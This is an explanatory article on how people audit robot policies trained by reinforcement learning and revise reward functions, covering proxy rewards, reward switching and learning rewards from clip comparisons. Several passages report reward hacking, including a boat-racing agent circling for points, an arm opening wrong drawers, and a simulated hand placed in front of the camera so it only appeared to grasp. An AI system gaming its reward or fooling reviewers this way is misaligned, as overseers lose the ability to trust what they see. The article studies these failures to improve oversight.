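# Human auditing of learned robot policies and revision of reward functions during training

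## How a robot is trained on a reward, and why people review the result

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a formula scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour so that later attempts score higher. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk, grasp and carry so that they don't have to write out every movement. They still have to write the formula, though, and a robot that scores well may do things nobody wanted. Human auditing is one response to this problem. During training, people watch and judge pieces of the robot's behaviour, and their judgments change how the robot is scored.

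### One task: moving a cup of water

A robot arm moving a cup of water across a table reads its cameras and joint sensors many times a second and issues a motor command each time. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The policy is now usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A trajectory is the record of observations and actions from one attempt, and a segment is any unbroken piece of that record, such as the two seconds in which the arm lifts the cup.

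The reward function gives each step a number. For this task the simplest version pays 1 when the cup arrives on the target spot and 0 at every other step. Other versions also pay for intermediate stages, as Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, notes. What training tries to raise is the total over the whole attempt, the return. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it for a trajectory τ of H steps as

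$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

Here s_h is the situation at step h, a_h is the action the robot takes there, and R(s_h, a_h) is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. As a rule of thumb, rewards matter over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.99 means a horizon of about 100 steps (Roy, 2024, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

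With γ = 0.99, a careful run that sets the cup down at step 100 has a return of 0.99^100, or about 0.37. A hurried run that sets it down at step 60 has a return of about 0.55, even if it spills water on the table along the way.

A common way to raise the average return is the policy-gradient update, which after each batch of attempts shifts the parameters θ a little:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

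π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took. G_t is the discounted reward the robot collected from that step on, b(s_t) is an estimate of what it usually collects from there, and α sets the size of the shift. The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. The update therefore makes an action more likely if it preceded a better result than usual and less likely if it preceded a worse one. Over thousands of attempts, the robot comes to carry the cup in the hurried way.

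Roy derives this update by writing the probability of a trajectory as a product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and of the physical world's responses. The probabilities of the world's responses do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the update, and engineers don't need a model of how water sloshes. The reward only multiplies each nudge, so engineers can replace the reward function without rebuilding the learning algorithm, although learning may not go smoothly afterward.

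### What the reward leaves out

Bharadhwaj gives the example of a robot rewarded for putting a cup of water in the right place. That reward doesn't discourage the robot from spilling water on electronics on the table. A sensible person might move the electronics first, but under that reward the extra movement earns nothing and takes time. A penalty for collisions would not help much either, because water can spill without the arm touching anything. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) includes a test scenario in which a robot carries water near a laptop, where the main hazard is a spill from above.

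*OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for robot simulators that gives every object a health score of 100 and lowers it when knocks, heat or liquid damage the object. A run counts as safe only if the robot finishes the task and every object's score stays above 95. On the task "Move Cup of Water", 20% of the policy's runs were safe. After the researchers trained the policy further on a reward that subtracted a penalty proportional to the damage, the share rose to 100%.

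A formula can cover spills once someone has thought of them, but anticipating such problems is the hard part. Users of the add-on must also specify by hand how much liquid each object tolerates and how fast it deteriorates beyond that.

Robots also finished tasks unsafely in other tests. Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a general-purpose robot model from Nvidia, which opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of attempts but did so without damage in only 4%. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checked seven robot policies against written safety rules on 90 simulated tasks and found violations even in successful runs. For plating and serving food, the rate of violations per opportunity was higher in successful runs (about 0.10) than across all runs (about 0.06). Both results come from simulators, which give the software the exact position and condition of every object, so the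 rates may not carry over to a real kitchen. They still make it hard to treat a success rate as a measure of good behaviour.

The reward function a designer writes is a proxy reward, a stand-in for an objective that nobody can write down exactly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the gap between the two with an engineer who builds a robot to cross grass and dirt. She rewards it for reaching its target quickly and for keeping off the grass where possible. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function has no sensible value for it, and a robot that meets lava may drive straight into it. The training ground has no lava, so her reward function and one that forbids lava would produce the same behaviour there, and testing on that ground could not tell them apart.

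Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the best-known case, which comes from a boat-racing video game. Researchers trained a program on the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The program instead circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It caught fire and rammed other boats, but scored about 20% higher than human players. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reward hacking as a daily practical problem and gives the example of a robot that sets off a sensor without doing the job.

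*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses the term more narrowly, for clever solutions that satisfy the formula but defeat its purpose. It classifies damage that the formula doesn't account for as a negative side effect, such as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase to work faster. By that definition, the wet laptop is a side effect. The distinction matters less to someone watching the robot, because in both cases the robot gets a high score for the wrong behaviour.

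Reward hacking can also occur while a policy's success rate improves. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model (a learned reward function) that scored camera images of each attempt. They then tested the policy on a physical arm. Before this training, the arm opened the right drawer in 10.8% of trials and failed by opening a wrong one in 8.3%. Afterwards, it opened the right drawer in 17.5% and failed by opening a wrong one in 24.2%. When they trained instead on the simulator's exact record of task completion, success reached 20.0% and wrong-drawer failures rose only slightly, to 10.0%. An engineer who tracked only the reward and the success rate would have seen both rise, but anyone who knew the instruction and watched the videos could have seen the arm opening the wrong drawer.

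### Why people can judge what they could not specify

Someone writing a reward function has to decide in advance how to score every situation the robot might reach, while someone judging a segment only has to assess one situation that has already happened. Roy points out that designers check the formula against the scenarios they imagine, but a robot exploring a large environment ends up in others. The function is also awkward to fix, because rewards accumulate over time and its terms compete with each other. If the penalty for spilling is too small, a fast, sloppy run still earns more reward than a careful one. If it is too large, the robot may earn more by leaving the cup alone than by risking a drop.

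Experts have this difficulty too. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a study that asked 11 practitioners to choose between ready-made reward functions on behalf of somebody else. The study used a modified version of Hungry-Thirsty, a simulated world in which practitioners in earlier research had struggled to design rewards.

Judging a robot's behaviour also takes less skill than showing it what to do. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) observes that a supervisor may recognise correct behaviour in a complicated situation without being able to demonstrate it. For example, most people can see that a robot has got a laptop wet, though few could steer a seven-jointed arm smoothly around it.

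The most obvious limit of recognition is that a reviewer (anyone who judges the robot's behaviour) can object only to what they can see. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand from a single camera angle and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding visual cues for depth. Similarly, reviewers of the grass-and-dirt robot would not have objected to how it handled lava, because there was no lava for them to see.

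### Fresh experience and stored experience

How a change in the reward affects a policy depends on which experience the algorithm learns from. On-policy algorithms learn only from what the current policy has just done. The update given earlier is on-policy because it averages over the current policy's own trajectories, and older ones would bias it. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used on-policy algorithm, trained both the cup-moving and the drawer-opening policies described above.

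Off-policy algorithms also learn from older experience, which they keep in a replay buffer. Each entry records a situation, an action, the reward and the situation that followed. Many of these algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in situation s. The classic version, Q-learning, corrects the estimate one entry at a time:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

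The expression in brackets compares the old estimate with the sum of the reward r the robot received and the discounted value of the best next action. It does not depend on which policy produced the entry, so training can still use an attempt from last week.

Kaufmann and colleagues describe the usual tradeoff, in which on-policy training tends to be more stable and off-policy training gets more out of the same data. Using data efficiently matters a lot on a physical robot, where every attempt takes time and wears parts. But when an audit leads engineers to revise the reward function, the stored rewards become outdated, because the r in each entry came from the function in force at the time. If engineers add a spill penalty on Tuesday, Monday's spills stay in the buffer without a penalty unless someone recomputes their rewards. An on-policy algorithm avoids this problem because it scores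 its next batch entirely under the new reward, but it needs new attempts to collect that batch.

### Four choices in an audit loop

An audit loop is a repeated cycle of training the robot, reviewing segments and revising the objective. Anyone who sets one up has to make four decisions.

One choice in an audit is which segments of the robot's behaviour reviewers see. Whole attempts give them context but leave it unclear which action was at fault. Single steps locate the fault but are tedious to judge. Kaufmann and colleagues find that work on comparisons most often uses segments of intermediate length. It also matters which policy produced the segments. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of a simulated robot that should visit every tomato plant in a grid, but whose proxy reward also gives credit for standing at the sprinkler. The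 policy that maximises this proxy goes to the sprinkler and stays there. If designers correct the reward using only that policy's trajectories, they can keep correcting it for the same few squares while the robot never reaches the remaining tomatoes.

The verdict is whatever the reviewer returns. It may be a pass or fail, a score, a preference between two segments, a mark at the moment something went wrong, or a takeover, in which the person seizes the controls while the robot is acting. These forms differ in what they demand of the reviewer and in what engineers can learn from them. Scores require the reviewer to hold a steady standard across hundreds of segments. Preferences avoid that problem, but each one carries little information, because a reviewer who prefers one run to another doesn't indicate whether the reason was the dry laptop or the smoother grip.

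Engineers must revise the training objective in response to the reviewers' verdict. They can replace the entire reward function, add a term to it, or leave it unchanged and set a separate limit on unsafe behaviour. The effects of a small change are easier to predict, but it leaves any other flaws in the original formula in place.

Finally, the engineers decide how training resumes. The robot can continue from its present policy or start over, and its stored experience can be kept as it is, discarded, or rescored. The engineers must also decide whether the robot waits for people's verdicts. In the methods that Kaufmann and colleagues survey, people answer queries in their own time while the policy keeps learning from the latest version of the reward. Because the reward changes during training, the learning algorithm has to stay adaptable enough to follow it.

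Suppose a reviewer has watched the cup robot splash a laptop. There are seven main ways to respond. The reviewer can fail the segment, and training can switch to another reward function from a prepared set, as Bharadhwaj proposed. People can compare pairs of short segments, and a reward model can learn the whole reward from their preferences. The designer can keep the original formula and add a learned correction for its errors. People can label behavior as safe or unsafe to train a cost function, a separate score whose total must stay under a limit while the reward rises. Someone can rewrite the code that computes the reward after each review. A person can take the controls as the cup begins to tip, and the training algorithm can treat that takeover as the verdict. Finally, a learned judge, a model trained or prompted to give verdicts in a person's place, can review the robot while people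 audit the judge.

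## Passing or failing segments and switching the reward function

The simplest verdict is a pass or a fail, and the bluntest response to a fail is to train the robot on a different reward function. Homanga Bharadhwaj, of Carnegie Mellon University, combined them in a six-page paper in 2021. The paper is an outline with no experiments, and Bharadhwaj says it does not attempt to provide a concrete framework.

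Reviewers, whom the paper calls auditors, pass a segment only if the behaviour in it is both safe and compliant. Safe behaviour avoids catastrophic harm to the robot and to the people and objects around it. Compliant behaviour fits social norms and people's preferences. A robot that brings someone a cup and then drops it instead of handing it over may hurt nobody, but it isn't compliant.

Bharadhwaj doubts that fixed safety limits can replace human judgment during training, because researchers usually base the limits on simple checks, such as whether the robot has fallen over.

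### From training to the specification sheet

The paper divides the audit into verification, verified training and deployment, though in practice the training comes first. The robot starts with one proxy reward, and the reviewers hold a prepared set of others, which Bharadhwaj calls a bag. After each interval of training, every reviewer marks the latest segment, and the engineers combine the marks into one verdict. Training continues on the same reward if the segment passes; otherwise, the engineers swap in another from the bag.

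Verification takes place after training. The robot performs each task from beginning to end, reviewers pass or fail every segment, and engineers calculate the fraction that passed. The deployed robot comes with a specification sheet that lists this fraction for each task, so that users can decide where to rely on it.

The paper's sample sheet gives 0.87 ± 0.11 for Task 1, 0.52 ± 0.08 for Task 2 and 0.67 ± 0.12 for Task 3. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across reviewers, which measures how much they disagreed. These numbers only illustrate the format and are not results from a robot.

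The sheet is based on earlier work on image classifiers. In *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested conditions such as whether a face classifier stays above 95% accuracy while the head turns by up to a given angle. They calculated bounds on the classifier's output for a whole range of inputs at once, which can prove that its answer stays the same throughout that range. Their sheet listed ranges derived from these proofs, and a user could check whether a new image fell inside them.

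The robot sheet has no proofs or ranges. An entry of 0.87 for carrying cups does not show how full the cups were or what was on the table, and a jerky lift counts the same as a drenched laptop. How statistically reliable the entry is also depends on how many runs the reviewers saw.

### Long intervals and several policies

Bharadhwaj recommends a long interval between possible switches, because a policy may never become good at maximising a reward that keeps changing. The policy-gradient update takes many attempts to shift behaviour. If engineers changed the reward every two seconds, the robot would collect part of an attempt under one formula and the rest under another, and would learn little from either. A long interval also makes the verdict a better test of the reward. Early in training, a robot spills water under almost any formula because it hasn't learned to hold a cup, so an early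 fail is weak evidence against the reward.

The paper uses one length, Δt, for both the interval between switches and the segment that reviewers mark. This is a problem because training may need an interval of thousands of attempts, while a reviewer needs a clip short enough to judge. Engineers would probably have to sample short clips from a long interval, and the paper has no procedure for that.

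To prepare for switches, Bharadhwaj also suggests that the robot keep a probability distribution over the reward function's parameters, draw several reward functions from it and train a policy on each. After a switch, the robot would repeat this with reward functions similar to the replacement. For the cup robot, the samples might be spill penalties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If reviewers then failed the policy trained with the 0.1 penalty, a more cautious one might already exist. This helps only if the replacement resembles a reward function already sampled. Varying the spill penalty would not cover a replacement that added a term for the laptop's position. Several policies also take more training than one and give reviewers more behaviour to watch.

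### One review of the cup robot

Suppose the robot trains on the plain reward of 1 for delivering the cup, with a discount factor of 0.99. Three reviewers watch one attempt, cut into four segments.

| Reviewer | Grasp | Lift | Carry | Set down | Fraction passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | fail | pass | 0.75 |
| B | pass | fail | fail | pass | 0.50 |
| C | pass | pass | fail | pass | 0.75 |

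All three reviewers saw water land on the laptop during the carry, and B also found the lift too abrupt. Bharadhwaj leaves open how to combine the reviewers' marks, and the choice changes the fraction of segments that pass. By majority vote, three of the four segments pass, which gives 0.75. If one objection is enough to fail a segment, the fraction is 0.50. Averaging the reviewers' own fractions gives 0.67 ± 0.12, which happens to match Task 3 on the sample sheet. Only averaging gives a spread across reviewers.

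The carry fails under any of these rules, so the engineers switch the reward function. They have two candidates. Both subtract 0.3 from the plain reward's return, one if the cup tilts far enough to spill and the other if it passes over the laptop. The table gives the return for four ways of carrying the cup.

| Way of carrying the cup | Arrival step | Plain reward | With tilt penalty | With laptop penalty |
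|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted, over the laptop | 60 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tilted, around the laptop | 75 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Level, over the laptop | 100 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Level, around the laptop | 120 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the tilt penalty, the robot gets the most reward by carrying the cup level over the laptop, where one knock could still soak it. With the laptop penalty, it gets the most reward by hurrying around the laptop and spilling water on the table. The reviewers would presumably like the robot to keep the cup level and go around the laptop, but neither candidate gives that behaviour the highest reward. A reward function with both penalties would, but it isn't one of the candidates.

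### What a single mark leaves open

When a 50-step carry fails, the label doesn't show which step or steps were wrong. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) has evaluators mark a segment unsafe if the robot enters an unsafe situation at any point in it, so a pass means all 50 steps were judged safe, but a fail may be due to only one. Shorter segments narrow the search but can mislead, because the mistake may come before the visible damage. If a poor grip during the grasp tips the cup during the carry, the grasp segment passes and the carry segment fails.

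The mark also doesn't show which replacement reward function fits. Reviewers who object to the tilt and those who object to the route both give a fail, and Bharadhwaj gives no rule for choosing a reward function from the bag. Engineers could try the candidates in turn, but each trial would take another long interval of training.

A few comparisons would help more. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposes a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, for how well a reward function's ordering of trajectories matches a person's. When there are no ties, it is

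$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

where P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Suppose the reviewers rank the four ways of carrying the cup from the bottom row of the table (best) to the top (worst). That ranking contains six pairs. The plain reward orders all six wrongly and scores −1. The laptop penalty gets three right and scores 0, while the tilt penalty gets four right and scores 0.33. Given recordings of all four behaviours, engineers could choose the tilt penalty before training on either candidate, and they would see from its low score that they should look for something better. In the study of 11 practitioners choosing between ready-made rewards, access to the score raised the rate of successful choices by 41%. However, this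 example requires reviewers to rank trajectories, which is much more than passing or failing them.

### The obstacles that Bharadhwaj concedes

Bharadhwaj accepts that the scheme isn't practical as described. People can't watch a robot through hours or days of training, so engineers would have to automate parts of the process and call on reviewers less often. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe the same constraint in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour. They consider human verdicts the closest to what a task is meant to achieve but expensive to obtain, so researchers often use them to train cheaper automatic judges.

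A changing reward also makes the policy harder to optimise. A neural network may lose skills it learned under an earlier reward, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Bharadhwaj suggests borrowing methods from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn new skills without losing old ones.

Bharadhwaj considers the supply of replacement rewards the most important obstacle. Someone has to write the bag of reward functions, and each one is another imperfect proxy. Bharadhwaj argues that engineers should at least switch rewards when they see bad behaviour, rather than keep the reward fixed, but switching helps only if the bag contains a better reward.

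### How well experts write reward functions

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues observed 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, 17 of them doctoral students, as they designed rewards. Each had an hour to train a program in Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The program should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

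Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning that the policy it favoured fell short in at least one layout of the grid. Of the submissions, 83% worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, and 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only adjacent corners could therefore have submitted a faulty reward function without seeing it fail.

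One participant chose a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Under this function the best policy is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, collecting 0.3 at nearly every step. Going to the food would risk becoming thirsty on the way and receiving −1 per step. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants designed rewards by rating how good each situation seemed on its own. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time, although training maximises the total.

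Participants tried 4.1 reward functions each on average. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 had earlier tried and discarded one that did much better with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, because a designer can tune a reward to one algorithm and its settings without noticing. In a separate experiment, they ranked 5,196 reward functions by the performance each produced, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order). Reward functions that engineers tested by training from scratch might therefore perform worse than expected when switched in halfway through training, though the study didn't test that.

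Booth and colleagues acknowledge that Hungry-Thirsty is one toy world, but their participants' trial-and-error approach is typical. In the researchers' survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same practice in all eight publications whose authors described their design process.

Keeping several candidate reward functions gives some protection if one fails. If four designers each had an independent 53% chance of failing, all four would fail only about 8% of the time. But independence is doubtful because the main cause of failure was a habit that most participants shared.

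Better tools help people tune reward functions, but the work remains slow. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners tune the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them saw an expert's preferences between 15 pairs of clips, and six also saw the alignment score for each set of weights they tried. Policies trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were very small, and even participants who saw the score adjusted their weights 44 times on average to produce one reward function.

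Engineers can now ask a language model to write candidate reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives an example in which a model wrote eight for a simulated robot that had to press a button. All eight passed the initial checks, but the policies trained on them ranged from 89% success to 0%. A model can write candidates easily, but in this case it took eight training runs to find out how well they worked.

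### What later researchers built instead

No later system appears to have implemented reward switching triggered by reviewers. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on auditing AI systems, including Bharadhwaj's paper. About two-thirds of those documents propose an audit method rather than apply an existing one, and only 6.9% deal with robots. Wan and colleagues identify four roles for human judges of robot policies, but choosing the next reward function is not one of them. The roles are comparing trajectories, scoring them, taking over the controls and checking runs generated by a simulator or video model.

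The most closely related algorithm, from *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024), divides training time among a prepared set of reward functions. It trains a separate policy on each and gives more time to the policies that look most promising on a fixed task reward. Each policy keeps its own reward function throughout, so none has to adapt to a switch. At the largest training budget, this achieved a 56% higher task reward than giving every candidate equal time.

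The algorithm has no reviewers, though, and relies on a task reward to identify the winner. Zhang and colleagues note that such a reward is hard to write when the goal includes a quality like a "nice" walking style. The cup robot has the same problem, since a reward that reliably measured how well the robot carried the cup would have made the bag unnecessary.

*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses simple human verdicts, but it learns a reward function from them instead of switching to one written in advance. People watch short clips and rate each one, for example as good or bad, and a neural network learns to predict reward from the ratings. One rating still carries little information, but many together can show what the good clips have in common.

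## Learning the whole reward from comparisons of short clips

People can watch two short clips of the robot and choose the better one, instead of rating clips one at a time. A neural network learns from their choices how much reward to give each step, so nobody has to write a reward function.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the best-known case for this approach. It gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks whose reward is hard to write as a formula. People comparing two clips only need to recognise good behaviour, as they do when passing or failing a segment.

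A learned reward also saves reviewers time, because a model trained on their comparisons of a small sample of clips can score the rest. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of the policies' behavior.

### From live scores to comparisons

In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, an earlier system that also learned a reward model from people. A trainer watched the program and scored its behaviour as it acted. The scores could be any number, and the program fitted its reward model to them by regression, as Lee, Smith and colleagues describe in *B-Pref* (2021). TAMER's tasks were simple enough to learn quickly. Some other early methods learned only while a trainer was giving feedback, which Christiano and colleagues considered infeasible for tasks that take thousands of hours.

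Researchers had used comparisons instead of scores on small problems, but they usually asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues switched to clips of one to two seconds. They collected roughly 100 times as many comparisons as the earlier work, with less than 10 times the human effort.

### How the 2017 algorithm works

Three processes run in parallel. In the first, the policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the latest version of the reward model predicts. In the second, the software cuts clips from the resulting trajectories and shows them in pairs to a reviewer, who compares them. In the third, the reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

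For the simulated robots, each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps. The reviewer could choose either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". The software discarded pairs marked "can't tell". A typical answer took three to five seconds.

The reward model learns by predicting these answers. It gives every step a reward, adds up the rewards in each clip and converts the two totals into a probability:

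$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here σ¹ ≻ σ² means that the reviewer prefers clip 1, r̂ is the reward model, and o and a are the robot's observation and action at each step. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work in a similar way, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss

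$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)} \Big( \mu(1) \log \hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2) \log \hat{P}[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

where μ(1) is 1 if the reviewer chose clip 1 and 0 if they chose clip 2, μ(2) is the reverse, and both are 0.5 for a tie. The loss is large when the reward model gave a low probability to the answer that the reviewer chose.

Suppose a reviewer compares two clips of the cup robot. In clip A the robot hurries with the cup tilted, and in clip B it carries the cup level. An early reward model gives A a total of 2.0 and B a total of 1.2, so it predicts that the reviewer will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 0.69. The reviewer chooses B. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.31, so the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17.

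The gradient of the loss pushes B's total up and A's total down, each with a strength of 0.69, the probability that the model had assigned to A being preferred. If one round of training moves each total by half that amount, A falls to about 1.66 and B rises to about 1.55. The probability of the reviewer's answer is then 0.47, and the loss is 0.75. If the model had already assigned B a probability of 99%, the comparison would have barely changed the totals.

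One answer doesn't show which steps made the rejected clip worse. But the reward model scores each step from its observation and action, and over hundreds of comparisons, steps with a tilted cup will appear mostly in rejected clips. Giving those steps a low reward is the simplest way to fit all the answers.

A mistaken click can produce a large loss under the formula above. If two clips' totals differ by 6 and the reviewer clicks the wrong clip, the loss is 6.0. Christiano and colleagues added several safeguards, including an assumption that reviewers answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of either answer therefore never falls below 5%, and the loss never exceeds about 3.0.

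They also trained three reward models, each on a different random resampling of the comparisons, and averaged their outputs. To choose clips, the software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed the reviewer those on which the three models' predictions differed most. The researchers called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Lee and colleagues later found that it did better than random choice on a simulated four-legged robot.

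### What 700 comparisons achieved

Christiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on eight simulated robot tasks that already had written rewards. They hid those rewards during training and used them to grade the results. With 700 comparisons, the policies nearly matched policies trained on the written rewards, although training was less stable. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as error-free answers computed from the written reward. The human results came from one run per task.

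On one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers worked considerably better than computed ones. Reviewers had instructions to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved a useful hint. The written reward had a similar bonus, but it was less effective.

The researchers also taught behaviours for which they had no written reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. A simulated two-legged robot learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, knowing both the goal and the algorithm.

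They then removed or changed parts of the method to see which mattered. When reviewers compared single steps instead of clips, the policies did much worse for the same number of comparisons. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per second of video. Reviewers needed some time to understand any clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to clip length. A short clip can still leave out too much. In the video game Q*bert, a policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because the clips were confusing.

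In another test, the reward model learned from each clip's exact total reward instead of from comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though an exact total carries more information than a choice between two clips. The researchers attribute this to wide variation in the size of rewards, which made exact totals hard to predict. On video games, neither method was consistently better.

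The test most important to an audit loop collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then learned only from the behaviour of an untrained policy and captured only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and they repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely. As a policy improves, it reaches situations that no reviewer has judged, so reviewers have to keep comparing clips throughout training.

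### What people compare when they compare clips

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher summed reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people also consider where a clip starts and where it leads. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall but ends before the crash, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, yet most people would presumably prefer it.

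They propose that people choose by regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If each action has a predictable effect,

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

V\*(s) is the return from situation s if the robot acts as well as possible from then on. A clip of ideal behaviour has a regret of 0, and each mistake increases the regret. When outcomes depend on chance, the full definition excludes luck, so the best decision has no regret even if its result is unlucky.

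An example adapted to the cup robot shows how the two assumptions can conflict. Suppose the reward is −1 for each step until the cup arrives, −3 for spilling a few drops on the table, and −20 for soaking the laptop. Both clips last two steps and begin ten steps from the target. In clip A, the cup starts level, and the arm tips it so far that it will certainly soak the laptop, but the clip ends before any water falls. In clip B, the cup is already tipping at the start, and the arm rights it as well as possible, spilling a few drops.

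| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return from the start | −10 | −13 |
| Reward during the clip | −2 | −5 |
| Best possible return from the end | −28 | −8 |
| Regret | 20 | 0 |

A reviewer who adds up rewards chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^−3), or about 0.95, while one who judges by regret almost certainly chooses B.

Knox and colleagues tested which assumption fits people better by asking online workers to compare clips of a delivery vehicle in a grid world. The vehicle earned 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and incurred different penalties on different road surfaces. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than summed reward did. Rewards learned by assuming regret also produced policies that fitted people's interests better.

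They also proved that when reviewers judge clips by summed reward, even unlimited comparisons can fail to determine the right behaviour. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better because its average reward is 0.5. If the win were worth 9 instead, the average would be −0.5 and the safe action would be better. A perfectly consistent reviewer who compares outcomes ranks the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last in both cases, so the answers can't show which action is right. Choices based on regret would show it, because they rank the decisions.

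The evidence for regret comes from a small, predictable world with simple rules. Regret also assumes that reviewers can recognise good decisions, which is harder for people who know little about the task. They might not realise, in the cup example, that the tilted cup can no longer be saved. Instructions can probably also influence the choice. Christiano and colleagues told reviewers to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which would have encouraged them to ignore what came next.

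Comparing complete attempts at a task largely avoids the problem. If two attempts start in the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance, the two assumptions lead to the same predictions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses comparisons to correct an existing reward, and has people compare whole trajectories for a similar reason.

### What the reward model learns if people choose by regret

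Most algorithms still assume summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that when this assumption is wrong, the network approximates the optimal advantage instead of a reward. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in a situation and negative for any other. In the cup example, the action that tips the cup too far to recover gets −20, although no water has fallen yet. Every step in clip B gets 0, including the one that spills a few drops, because no better action was possible.

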